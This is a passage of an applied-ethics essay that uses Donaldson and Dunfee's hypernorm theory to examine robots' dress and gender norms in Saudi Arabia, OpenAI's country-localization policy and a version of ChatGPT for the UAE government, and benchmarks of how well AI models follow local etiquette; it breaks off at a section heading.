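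Donaldson and Dunfee imagine people from every country agreeing on ground rules for business. These people would want to be free to form communities with their own norms, so they would leave each community a "moral free space". They would also have deep convictions about right and wrong, so they would limit that space. Donaldson and Dunfee coined the word "hypernorms" for these limits.

A manager who wants to know whether a local norm binds the company can proceed in four steps:

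1. Identify the community and check that most of its members really follow the norm.
2. Check that the norm is "authentic", which requires that members can speak against it and can leave the community.
3. Check the norm against hypernorms. A norm that conflicts with one has no moral authority.
4. If acceptable norms of two communities conflict, use the priority rules.

There are six priority rules, which amount to the following:

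- A transaction that stays within one community, and does no significant harm to outsiders, follows that community's norms.
- If a community already has a way of settling such conflicts, use it, with the same condition about harm.
- The larger or more global the community a norm comes from, the more weight it has.
- Norms that sustain the economic environment come before norms that might damage it.
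- Where several norms conflict, it counts in favor of one if others are consistent with it.
- A precise norm usually comes before a vague one.

The framework handles simple cases well. If hotel staff bow in one country and shake hands in another, both customs fall within moral free space, and a hotel's robot should use the local one. For a robot on a stage in Riyadh, the priority rules can favor different norms. The first rule favors Saudi dress if the audience is local, but it may not apply at a summit for foreign investors, where the third could favor whatever is usual at international conferences. The priority rules don't matter if the norm has already failed the second or third step.

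### Who decides what counts as a hypernorm

Donaldson and Dunfee distinguish three kinds of hypernorm. Procedural ones protect the rights to speak and to leave. Structural ones, such as property rights and fair treatment under the law, keep political and social institutions working. Substantive ones concern what is right and good, and they cause most of the difficulty because someone has to identify them.

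The two authors provide a checklist of eleven types of evidence. A principle is more likely to be a hypernorm if, for example, it has support from well-known nongovernmental organizations, global business associations, international professional bodies or the laws of many countries, or if it is consistent with the major religions and philosophies. They also list three types of counterevidence, one of which is that applying the principle would violate a widely recognized human right. They thought the procedure was relatively easy to use.

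Scherer (2015), in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, objects that nothing explains why there are exactly eleven types of evidence or how to weigh them against each other. The evidence may also reflect who had the power to shape it, since governments, religions and business associations all promote their own interests and ideologies. Scherer thinks people should perhaps question a principle more if every institution on the list supports it.

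Gender rules illustrate both problems. International standards and the laws of many countries support equal treatment of men and women, while some religious authorities require women, but not men, to cover their hair. The checklist includes both as evidence but doesn't rank them. Men have also led most of the institutions on the checklist.

One of Donaldson and Dunfee's test cases was Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, which rested on religious law and custom. Scherer asks why, and under what conditions, international standards against discrimination should take priority over such a ban. In another case, workers at a Korean chemical plant refused to wear helmets because of local customs. A third case involved market researchers who hide their client's identity. Donaldson and Dunfee declined to treat truth-telling as a binding hypernorm there, although nearly every religion and legal system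 supports truth-telling. These decisions may all be sensible, but they seem to depend more on Donaldson and Dunfee's judgment than on the checklist. Dunfee conceded in 2006 that some people applying the theory had found hypernorms hard to identify.

Scherer would rely more on procedure. On this view, which comes from the German tradition of discourse ethics, a norm becomes valid through argument among the people concerned, so nobody can establish it alone. Donaldson later agreed that he and Dunfee had neglected this. It is good advice for a deployer who can talk freely with the people a rule binds. But it helps least where a rule is most suspect. Women who risk punishment for criticizing a dress code are unlikely to criticize it to a robot company, so the company learns very little from hearing no objections.

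People can also agree on a hypernorm and still disagree about what it requires. In 2011 France banned the face veils that some Muslim women consider a religious duty. Supporters of the ban appealed to sexual equality and freedom of expression, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while critics considered it intolerant. It might be easier to defend a narrower standard that nobody should punish a woman for covering or uncovering her head, with exceptions for practical needs such as identity checks. This standard would count against forced veiling and most bans on veils.

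Even this standard doesn't determine what a robot should wear. A robot has no freedom to lose, so putting a headscarf on it or leaving one off doesn't wrong it. The choice matters because of how it affects the women who live under the rule.

### Sophia in Riyadh

On October 25, 2017, a robot called Sophia appeared on a panel at the Future Investment Initiative, an economic summit in Riyadh. Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong had built it in 2015 with a woman's face. The moderator, Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC, announced that Saudi Arabia had made it a citizen. The robot wore neither a headscarf nor an abaya, the long cloak that Saudi women wore in public, and no male guardian accompanied it.

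Smithsonian Magazine's *Saudi Arabia Gives Robot Citizenship* says the abaya was mandatory at the time, under a strictly enforced dress code. Proto Thema's *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to female robot* (2017), which reproduces an ABC News report, adds that women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. Dazed's *Sophia the robot has become the first humanoid citizen* says women needed a male companion in public, but this overstates the rule, since many women went to work or the shops without one. Women still couldn't drive, although the king had announced a month earlier that the ban would end.

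The dress code fails the second step of Donaldson and Dunfee's test. Women who needed a man's permission to leave the country did not have a free right of exit, and those who spoke out against the rules took a serious risk. Under their theory, the code therefore had no moral authority over Hanson Robotics, even if it violated no hypernorm on the checklist. Following it might still have been prudent, particularly if local staff could have been punished for a breach.

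Most critics used Sophia's bare head to draw attention to the women who had to cover theirs, not to ask that the robot be covered. One Twitter user asked how Sophia could go without a guardian or an abaya. An Arabic hashtag had the robot calling for an end to guardianship. *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to a robot for the first time ever* cites a BBC count that people tweeted this hashtag a third as often as a popular one about the news itself. The Las Vegas Review-Journal quotes Ali al-Ahmed, a critic of the Saudi government, contrasting women who couldn't leave the house with Sophia "running around".

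The robot's citizenship probably did more damage than its missing headscarf. GBH's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) quotes Hadeel Shaikh, a Saudi woman whose four-year-old daughter has a Lebanese father. She said that it "hit a sore spot" to see a robot become a citizen when her daughter couldn't, an objection that would have applied even if the robot had worn an abaya. According to the article, Saudi Arabia didn't grant citizenship to the children of Saudi women married to foreigners. Foreign workers couldn't become citizens either, however long they had lived there.

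Citizenship also changed how people saw Sophia's bare head. Theresa May and Angela Merkel had both gone without headscarves when they met Saudi leaders that spring, so people were used to exemptions for prominent foreign visitors. As a foreign company's product on tour, Sophia might have fallen under the same exemption. Once the organizers presented the robot, which had a woman's face, as a Saudi citizen, the natural comparison was with Saudi women.

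Strictly speaking, the robot didn't have freedoms that women lacked. Nobody could say what its citizenship allowed it to do, and Hanson Robotics hadn't answered when GBH published. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the citizenship a stunt and objected to the idea of "a supposed equal you can turn on and off." Only the organizers and the company gained any freedom, because they could show an uncovered female figure on a public stage.

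But this strengthens the critics' complaint in one respect. Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, told GBH that the citizenship was largely a public relations exercise aimed at international investors. If so, the authorities were willing to set aside a rule about female modesty when it suited them. A woman who had been told all her life that the rule was sacred could reasonably find that insulting, even if she knew the robot was a machine.

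### Sara and Muhammad

In February 2023, a Riyadh company called QSS AI & Robots presented a humanoid robot called Sara at a technology fair. It wears an abaya, and IBTimes UK's *Robotics Under Sharia Law* adds a hijab. Pulse Uganda's *Saudi Arabia's first humanoid robot knows not to talk about sex*, which carries a Business Insider interview, quotes the company's head, Elie Metri, as saying that Sara "knows that she's a girl" and is 25 years old. It is also supposed to be nice and to avoid sex and politics, "because we're in Saudi Arabia". (Limits of this kind on what a machine may say are common in chatbots, too.)

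The rules had loosened since Sophia's visit. Women could legally drive from June 2018, and from August 2019 those aged 21 and over could travel abroad without a guardian's permission. In a March 2018 CBS interview, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that the law required women to dress decently but didn't specify an abaya or a black head covering. Many women still wore both, from conviction, habit or family pressure. Others chose more colorful abayas or stopped wearing them.

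Sara's abaya was therefore more of a choice than it would have been in 2017, though perhaps not mainly one about modesty. QSS markets its robots under a "Saudi Made" program, and its male robot, Muhammad, wears a thobe and a red keffiyeh, the usual clothes of a Saudi man. Visitors could take both outfits as national costume, but Saudi women have faced punishment within living memory for not wearing the abaya. The garment can be a costume, an act of devotion or an imposition, depending on the woman wearing it, and a robot's designer can't choose which of these people will think of.

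Muhammad also made headlines in March 2024, over a video from that year's fair that appears to show the robot's hand reaching toward the backside of Rawya Kassem, a reporter for Al Arabiya. She responded with a stern look and a raised palm. Metri said that the robot was only moving its hands as people do when they talk, and that Kassem stood so close that it lightly touched her jacket. He also said that nobody in the Middle East saw the incident as bad, "because they know it's a robot."

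That last claim is hard to reconcile with the reporter's reaction. She may have known that the robot had no intent and still not have wanted its hand there. The claim also fits poorly with Sara's design. If people in the region excuse a robot from the norm against touching women because it is a robot, they could presumably excuse it from wearing an abaya for the same reason.

If we judge each norm by what it protects, the priorities are the opposite of the company's. The norm against touching protects the woman who would be touched, and a robot can violate it as easily as a person can, so it clearly applies to robots. A dress code for women can't protect a robot's modesty, because a robot has none. It might spare some onlookers embarrassment, but that is a weaker reason to follow it. A company that wants its robots to respect Saudi norms should first make sure they don't touch women.

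### What exemption and compliance convey

When a robot looks like a woman, its deployer conveys something by having it either follow or ignore a local dress or gender rule for women. Women who have to obey the rule may feel mocked if the robot ignores it, while the deployer may seem to approve of the rule if the robot follows it. How serious either problem is depends on the setting.

Exempting a robot from a rule is most insulting when the people who enforce the rule grant the exemption, as the Saudi state did with Sophia. An uncovered robot built by a Saudi women's group as a protest would have been different, because the people bound by the rule would have chosen to leave its head bare. An exemption can also help critics unintentionally. The guardianship hashtag worked because the contrast between Sophia's treatment and Saudi women's was so easy to see. Crediting Sophia with the reforms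 of the next two years would go too far, since the government had its own economic reasons to pursue them.

Compliance is most troubling when the machine also seems to speak for the rule. An abaya on a robot is weak evidence that anyone supports the dress code, because everybody knows that the robot didn't choose it. If Sara told visitors that it felt honored to dress modestly, the company would be advertising the rule through an invented woman who can never disagree. The same goes for Metri's combination of "nice" with silence about politics. Women in Saudi Arabia can still face punishment for political activism, and a pleasant female figure that never raises the subject fits that situation rather too well. A human employee who stays silent may at least have private opinions. (Metri's remark was about Sara, and it is possible that Muhammad avoids the same topics.)

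Making a robot enforce the rule would be far worse than either course. A reception robot that asked women to cover their hair, or reported those who didn't, would help punish women for breaking a contested norm. A deployer should refuse such a function even if it agrees to dress the robot in an abaya.

Saudi women don't all want the same thing, so a company can't settle the matter by consulting one of them. Shaikh objected to the citizenship and Kassem to being touched, but neither said how a robot should dress. Women who work for the deployer also have a stake in the decision. *Catch-22* (Aldossari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) draws on 29 interviews at a multinational in Saudi Arabia and describes women there as trying to reconcile contradictory expectations from their organization and from society. A foreign company that shows off an uncovered robot as a sign of its progressive values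 may make this harder. A local woman who has to present the robot may face questions from her relatives and neighbors after the company's executives have flown home.

A deployer should ask women privately for their views, including those who would work with the robot, and shouldn't ask them to defend their answers in front of managers or officials. If the women disagree with each other, the deployer has some reason to prefer whatever draws the least attention to the robot's sex.

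### Machines with no apparent gender

The simplest way to avoid the dispute is to build a robot that doesn't look like a woman or a man. A dress code for women then doesn't apply, so nobody has to put a headscarf on the robot, and nobody can complain that a robot that looks like a woman is excused from a rule women must follow.

Sara's job doesn't seem to require a female body. According to IBTimes UK, QSS developed its robots with a Belgian firm, Zorabotics, whose co-chief executive, Tommy Deblieck, wants Sara to control smart devices from more than 2,000 brands. The robot would serve people at home roughly as a concierge or personal assistant does. A robot can switch on the air conditioning without having an age, a sex or clothes. Leaving these out would also avoid the stereotype of the obliging female assistant, which is as much a problem in Belgium as in Saudi Arabia.

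People may give the machine a gender anyway, and their language can encourage this. In Arabic, the word for "you" has masculine and feminine forms, so anyone who talks to a robot has to pick one. This probably matters less than it seems, since the Arabic word for "car" is feminine and nobody thinks a car needs a headscarf. A woman's name, face and figure lead people to compare a robot with women much more than grammar does, and the effect of a voice may fall somewhere in between.

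A company might also lose customers, because more people in the Dubai survey accepted mechanical robots with a very humanlike shape than those with a less humanlike one. But the survey figures don't show that people wanted robots with breasts or a beard, and a robot can have a head, arms and hands without either. Some people would prefer robots that look less human, like the Dubai respondent who objected to humanlike robots on religious grounds.

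A more serious objection is that neutral design can leave local women out. Some Saudi women may enjoy seeing a robot that looks and dresses like them, after decades of machines with Western faces. If foreign companies avoid the abaya because they are uncomfortable with it, women who wear it gladly may conclude that the companies are uncomfortable with them too. This is a good reason to let a community choose a female robot in local dress for its own purposes, such as a museum exhibit about Saudi life, but a weak reason to make one the default for a machine that checks in patients or controls the lights.

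A robot without a gender can still violate gender norms. In women-only gyms and wedding halls, and at home among close relatives, many Saudi women take off their abayas and headscarves because no unrelated man can see them. Sara and Muhammad both have cameras and microphones. If a robot in such a room sends its pictures to a male technician, it defeats the norm's purpose, whether the camera is in a female figure in an abaya or a plain white box. The deployer should store the recordings only on the robot or switch the camera off, and a shutter over the lens would let the women see for themselves that it is off.

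## Custom, law and government policy in localized chatbots

In Saudi Arabia, custom, law and the government's wishes have not always matched on women's dress, so a company that promised to respect "local values" there would have had to say which it meant.

The same problem comes up in localization, which means adapting an AI system to the language, law and customs of one country. For a chatbot, "local values" can mean three things:

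- what people in the country hold, including their social norms and moral convictions
- what the country's law requires
- what its government wants said

A company needs different evidence for custom, law and government policy. To find out which norms people hold, it has to ask them, preferably anonymously. It can read the law in a statute or court order, and outsiders can check its interpretation. A government's wishes may appear only in a contract or a conversation with an official, which outsiders can't check.

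The reasons for following custom, law and government policy also differ. Valentini's argument from respect supports following the norms people hold, provided their commitment to them is authentic. Laws carry penalties, and they also have some democratic authority where voters can replace the lawmakers. A government preference that is neither popular nor law has roughly the same moral weight as a request from a large customer. In practice the three overlap, because a government can make its preferences law, and years of state television can lead people to adopt them.

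### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's localization policy. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop the most capable models themselves, so most will want to adapt an existing one. Its OpenAI for Countries program helps governments do so. One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

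OpenAI's main rule is that localization may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. A tutor for Estonian students could explain fractions in Estonian, in the order their textbooks do. It couldn't tell them that Estonia joined the Soviet Union voluntarily in 1940, even if a future government preferred that version. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, though not the information itself. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds.

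These promises don't cover every deployment. The policy builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the version released that October, OpenAI (2025) made some commitments for all deployments and others only for its own consumer products, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. It encourages developers who build on its models, and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to keep the consumer commitments too, but doesn't require it.

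| Commitment | OpenAI's own consumer products | Developers' apps and organizations' subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No targeted or large-scale manipulation or exclusion | Required | Required |
| Privacy safeguards | Required | Required |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
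| No change to the substance or balance of facts | Required, except to comply with the law | Encouraged |
| Notice of omissions and additions | Required | Encouraged |

The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities subscribe to, so even there the rule about facts seems to be only a recommendation.

The exception for legal compliance comes from the Model Spec. OpenAI left it out of the policy's sentence about facts, though the promise to mark legally required omissions implies it. The exception applies regardless of who made the law or how, so it covers a ruler's decree against criticizing the ruler as well as a democratic parliament's ban on Nazi symbols. The commitments that cover all deployments act as hypernorms that limit what a law can require. For example, helping the police compile a list of gay users would be persecution, but leaving a paragraph out of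 an answer probably wouldn't be.

Users and developers can also change how objective a model is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the default of objectivity, which is meant to keep any change visible. This works well when users give the instruction themselves, since someone who asks for the best case against gay marriage knows that she will get one side. But when an organization gives the instruction, its users usually can't see it. OpenAI justifies the freedom it gives developers by trusting that overly restrictive ones will be "less competitive in an open market," but a government department that issues permits has no competitors.

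OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values. One is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found no change in the red-line principles, which contain the legal exception. The top-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override, now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws.

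In the new version, custom is therefore a default and law is a firm limit. The ranking doesn't list the government's wishes separately, but a government can still influence a model by passing a law or becoming a customer, and the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can do both.

### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, an article for the news site Semafor, that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. The article appeared on the day OpenAI published its localization policy. OpenAI's partner is G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked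 on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

This product reflects all three meanings of local values. Its dialect is a matter of custom, its content restrictions may come from law, and its political line is government policy. Even the dialect is the custom of a minority, since most people in the UAE are South Asian.

The evidence for the political line is thin because it comes from one unnamed person, who described what the customer hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to. How much such a line would matter also depends on who uses the chatbot. A ministry's press office will want the government's view in statements it drafts with the chatbot, as it would from a human press officer, and readers know whose statement they are reading. But students or people at a public information desk would take the answers as information. If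 the chatbot systematically steered them toward the monarchy's view, that would arguably be the large-scale manipulation OpenAI prohibits everywhere. That prohibition is much vaguer than the rule about facts, though, which OpenAI doesn't seem to apply to a government's version.

OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content and notifying the user. Anyone who suspects the government's version is slanted could ask both the same question and compare the answers. This safeguard helps only people who have access to both versions and think to check.

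The relationship has grown since then. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026. Under one of them, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. This is a fairly harmless way to localize a model to the law, because an assessment based on a specific rule can be challenged. Another agreement, for five years, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. If schools get a version with a political line, the distinction between a press office and the public will no longer offer much reassurance.

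According to a senior Abu Dhabi official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), the government partnership began in early 2026, about when Albergotti's report appeared. It is unclear whether the specially tuned ChatGPT is part of that partnership, whether anyone uses it yet, and what restrictions it has.

OpenAI has a financial reason to please the UAE. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking more money from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the November deals. This is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's word alone, though it doesn't show that the company has bent its rules for the UAE.

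### One question, four responses

Albergotti uses gay rights as an example of a subject on which a local law might restrict ChatGPT. Imagine a country that punishes sex between men and also bans "promoting" homosexuality. A group of lawyers is campaigning for repeal. A user asks what rights gay people have there and whether anyone is trying to change the law. A chatbot could respond in four ways:

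- A full answer describes the offense and the penalty, the lack of protection against dismissal or eviction, the lawyers' campaign, and the arguments for and against repeal.
- An answer in a changed tone gives the same facts in the local dialect, avoids slang, and acknowledges that many people there consider the subject private or a matter of faith.
- An answer with a disclosed omission describes the offense, the penalty and the lack of protection. It then tells the user that it leaves out information about efforts to change the law, because the law prohibits promoting homosexuality.
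- An answer with a silent omission contains the same facts as the third, without the notice.

OpenAI's rule clearly permits the second response. Comparing the factual claims in the first two answers can help check that only the tone has changed, but it can miss slanted wording. Arabic has a neutral word for a gay man, *mithli*, and another common one, *shadh*, which means "deviant." An answer that used *shadh* could contain the same facts and still imply to a gay reader that something is wrong with him. The order of the facts can have a similar effect, as when an answer opens with three paragraphs of religious condemnation and mentions the lawyers only in half a sentence at the end. The requirement to preserve balance should exclude both, even where most people talk that way.

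The silent omission contains no false statement, so a rule against falsehoods alone would allow it. But the user asked whether anyone was trying to change the law, and she will probably conclude that nobody is. If many people privately favor repeal, such answers also help keep them from finding out that others agree, which is the same pluralistic ignorance as in the office chat, but across a whole country.

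Disclosing the omission prevents that false conclusion, because the user knows roughly what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. A notice about "efforts to change the law" suggests that such efforts exist, so a strict government might object to the notice as well. OpenAI could then use a vaguer notice, saying only that the law restricts information on this subject. If the law prohibited any notice, OpenAI would have to refuse such questions, leave the country, or decide that the exception for legal compliance also covers undisclosed omissions. The last option would defeat the purpose of its policy.

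The wording of the notice also matters. In Albergotti's example, ChatGPT might tell users that their request violates the law. That could frighten a teenager who only wanted to know what the law was, and the statement may well be wrong, since a ban on promoting something doesn't necessarily forbid asking about it. It would be better to tell users that the law restricts what ChatGPT can say.

Because "promotion" is a vague word, a cautious company may leave out more than the law requires. A strict prosecutor might object to sexual health advice for gay men, or to a warning that the police use dating apps to find them. OpenAI promises users of its consumer products easy access to safety-critical information, so it should read the law as narrowly as it plausibly can in such cases.

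### Access, respect and sovereignty

Companies that comply with such laws can appeal to access:

1. People use chatbots mostly for things no government objects to, such as homework, translation and work emails.
2. A government may block a chatbot that breaks its laws.
3. A chatbot with a few marked gaps is better for people than no chatbot.
4. So a company should leave out what the law requires if the alternative is losing access.

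The second premise is often doubtful, because many governments want the technology as much as the company wants the market. The UAE has just signed four agreements with OpenAI, which presumably gives the company some room to bargain. The third premise is true only while the gaps stay few, and every concession gives other governments a precedent to cite. It also depends on what alternatives people have. Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, since people can run small open models on their own devices without restrictions. But people who know how to install one are the least likely to depend on ChatGPT. For everyone else, the argument from access is fairly good, as long as the company discloses the gaps.

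Respect for people's values is a reason to adapt a chatbot's language, manners and teaching methods, and probably its tone on religious subjects. It is a much weaker reason to withhold facts. Many people in the imagined country may be committed to living by their religion's rules about sex, but fewer are likely to be committed to keeping a stranger from reading about a legal campaign on her own phone. Those who are would be asking her to bear a considerable burden for their sake.

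The argument from sovereignty is that a country, not a company in San Francisco, should decide how such an influential technology behaves there. OpenAI reports that governments have told it they want to build AI with the company, not just receive systems translated into their language. Unadapted chatbots are also subject to national influence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that the United States and China both try to control what their models say to spread their worldviews.

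But a government can claim to decide on its people's behalf only if they can object. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls OpenAI for Countries "rooted in democratic values" while announcing that the program's first partner is the UAE, a monarchy that doesn't allow political parties. The claim is much stronger for Estonia, where voters can remove a government that distorts the curriculum.

### Censorship and minorities

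Localization can also make censorship harder to notice. When a government bans a book, people can often learn its title and get a copy abroad. A chatbot writes a new text for each user, so there is no original to compare it with. The Decoder adds that even small changes to a culture's narratives can have lasting effects because generated text is so widespread. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

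Adapting a chatbot to a country's majority can also fail people outside that majority who are just as local. More than a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and a tutor based only on Estonian schoolbooks might serve their children badly. A gay man who grew up in the imagined country is local too, and he needs the missing information more than his neighbors do. The people who most need an omitted fact will often be those the majority or the government disapproves of.

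A company can avoid some of this by adapting to the user instead of the country. If a student writes in Russian, the tutor can answer in Russian, and a user who dislikes a formal tone can ask for a casual one. But users can't change a setting to restore what the law requires the company to leave out. This is a good reason to separate legal omissions from everything else a company calls localization, and to publish a list of them with the law that requires each one.

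### What disclosure can repair

A notice corrects the impression that an answer is complete and makes censorship easier to measure. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same thousand questions in every country each month and publish how many answers in each country came with a notice. A government that didn't want to rank highest might ask for less censorship.

But the user still doesn't have the information. She may not read a foreign language or have any other source she trusts. She may worry that her question has left a record, especially if the chatbot runs on computers in her country, as the UAE's permit pilot does. OpenAI's commitment to privacy covers all deployments, but a notice about a forbidden subject could still scare her away from asking again. And when a student pastes the answer into an essay, the notice will probably be missing, so her classmates won't know that anything was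 left out.

A notice can also be hard to produce reliably. If a separate filter deletes a passage, the company can easily have it insert a notice. Albergotti reports that OpenAI instead adapts its models to local markets through post-training, which means training a finished model further. A model that has learned to write less about a subject doesn't write a full answer and then cut it, so there may be no deleted text to report. OpenAI would have to train the model to give the notice as well, and compare its answers with those of the global version to see whether it does. Models are also somewhat unpredictable, and users can sometimes trick them into dropping their restrictions, so a model may leave something out without saying so or give a notice when it has left nothing out.

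Notices work least well for a political line, because it consists largely of emphasis, such as which achievements come first and which critics are mentioned. No single sentence can be marked as added. A ministry could instead put a permanent label on its chatbot stating that it presents the government's position. That would be honest, and enough for a press office. For a chatbot that answers the public, OpenAI should require both the label and the notices by contract, because at present it seems to require them only in its own consumer products.

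## How well current AI systems follow local norms

To follow a norm, a person or an AI system has to know it, notice that it applies, and act on it. A dinner guest in Egypt may not know that she should leave a little food on her plate, or she may know but not think of it during dinner, or she may think of it and empty the plate anyway because she's hungry. Researchers have tested AI systems on all three abilities, including whether they act on a norm that nobody has mentioned. The best models know a great deal about etiquette, but they often don't act on it.

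### Knowing a norm

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, drafted mostly by GPT-4. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested has to answer yes, no or neither when asked whether this was acceptable. The prompt includes either the rule itself, the country together with an abstract value such as respect for the host's effort, or only the country's name. If the prompt includes only "Egypt", the model has to supply the rule from its own knowledge.

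In 2024, the best models got 51 to 56 percent of the answers right when given only the country. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a corrected version of the stories, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.9 percent.

However, much of the shortfall comes from the test itself. For about 30 percent of the stories, the correct answer is "neither", because the rule that comes with the story has nothing to do with it. In one of them, someone greets a host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A model that sees the rule can notice the mismatch. A model that sees only "Peru" has no rule to compare the story with, so "yes" is a sensible answer, but it counts as a mistake. Leaving these stories out gives a better idea of what the models know:

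| Model | All stories, rule shown | All stories, country only | Acceptable acts, country only | Violations, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 65.3% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 55.9% | 96.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-4B (small, open) | 80.2% | 49.5% | 94.0% | 42.5% |

Where a norm did apply, Gemini 3.8 Flash was correct about 94 percent of the time when given only the country's name. GPT-5.6 Luna missed more than a third of the violations, so a traveler who asked it whether something was acceptable would get a "yes" too often. Gifts were the hardest subject. In 22 stories about unsuitable gifts in Latin America, one model judged all 22 gifts acceptable and another judged only one acceptable.

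It's hard to say how people would compare with AI systems. Rao and colleagues asked graduate students from India, China and South Korea about their own countries, and the majority answer was right 91.6 percent of the time. But the students judged only 12 stories per country, and they saw the abstract value as well as the country's name.

### Noticing that a norm applies

Singh and colleagues also showed models a rule and a story and asked only whether the rule applied. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly. The five small open models tended to say that a rule didn't apply when the character had broken it. Mistral-7B gave that answer 55 percentage points more often for violations than for acceptable acts. A chatbot that made this mistake would overlook a norm when its user was breaking it.

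A model also has to identify whom a norm applies to. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,348 norms that belong to particular cultures in 49 countries and 975 that it treats as universal, such as the ban on torture. Six of the 21 models tested sorted at least 97 percent of these norms correctly. But when the same six models had to assess statements that got the scope wrong, such as one presenting a Chinese rule about chopsticks as binding on everyone, they accepted the mistake or replaced it with another in 40 to 42 percent of cases.

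Liang and colleagues conclude that a model that can classify norms isn't necessarily safe in conversation. This is probably true, but their comparison exaggerates the gap between classification and conversation. About two-fifths of the statements credited a custom to the wrong neighboring country, and a model can identify a custom as local without being able to identify which country it comes from. The same model, GPT-5.5, also wrote the statements and judged the answers.

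Models could have read about all of these norms during training. An agent in an unfamiliar office or village may face rules that nobody has written down. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how well a newcomer learns such rules in simulated cafés, shops and post offices. Each community enforces one arbitrary rule, such as not using a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while running errands. It then runs new errands, and passes only if it completes them without breaking the rule.

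Claude Opus 5 passed 55.3 percent of these trials, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 percent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it passed 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. Human participants reached 88 percent, but this figure uses the best performance on each rule, so typical people would have done worse.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this rule, but the model revised it only after being penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. A robot that learned like these models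 would have to offend people before it learned their norms. Real sanctions are also harder to interpret than a red X, because people who give a dirty look often don't explain what prompted it.

### Keeping norms in conversation

The pipeline that Cheng and colleagues built to test chatbots in open conversation uses NormAd's rules and has four steps:

1. Write 40 prompts for each norm, varying what the user wants, how the norm comes up and whether the prompt names the country.
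2. Collect a chatbot's response to each prompt.
3. Have a language model pick out the norms that bear on the prompt.
4. Have a language model decide whether the response violates any of these norms or encourages the user to do so.

The table shows how often three chatbots violated norms in mid-2025, in the advice they gave and in their own manners:

| Chatbot | Advice, country not named | Advice, country named | Own manners, country not named | Own manners, country named |
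|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Only Gemini gave clearly better advice when the country was named. All three chatbots violated fewer norms of Western countries, such as the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and New Zealand, than of China and South Korea.

Newer models have superseded all three, so these rates are weak evidence about today's chatbots. They also don't measure how often violations happen in ordinary use, because some of the prompts were designed to encourage them. No human expert checked the AI judge's decisions. If the judge misjudges Korean politeness more often than British politeness, its errors could account for part of the difference between countries.

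An AI judge can be good enough to rate how appropriately models behave, but its ratings need to be checked. *CRISP* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate models' behavior in 222 situations and compared a sample of its ratings with those of human annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.73 between the AI judge and the humans, and 0.70 among the humans.

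### Acting without a reminder

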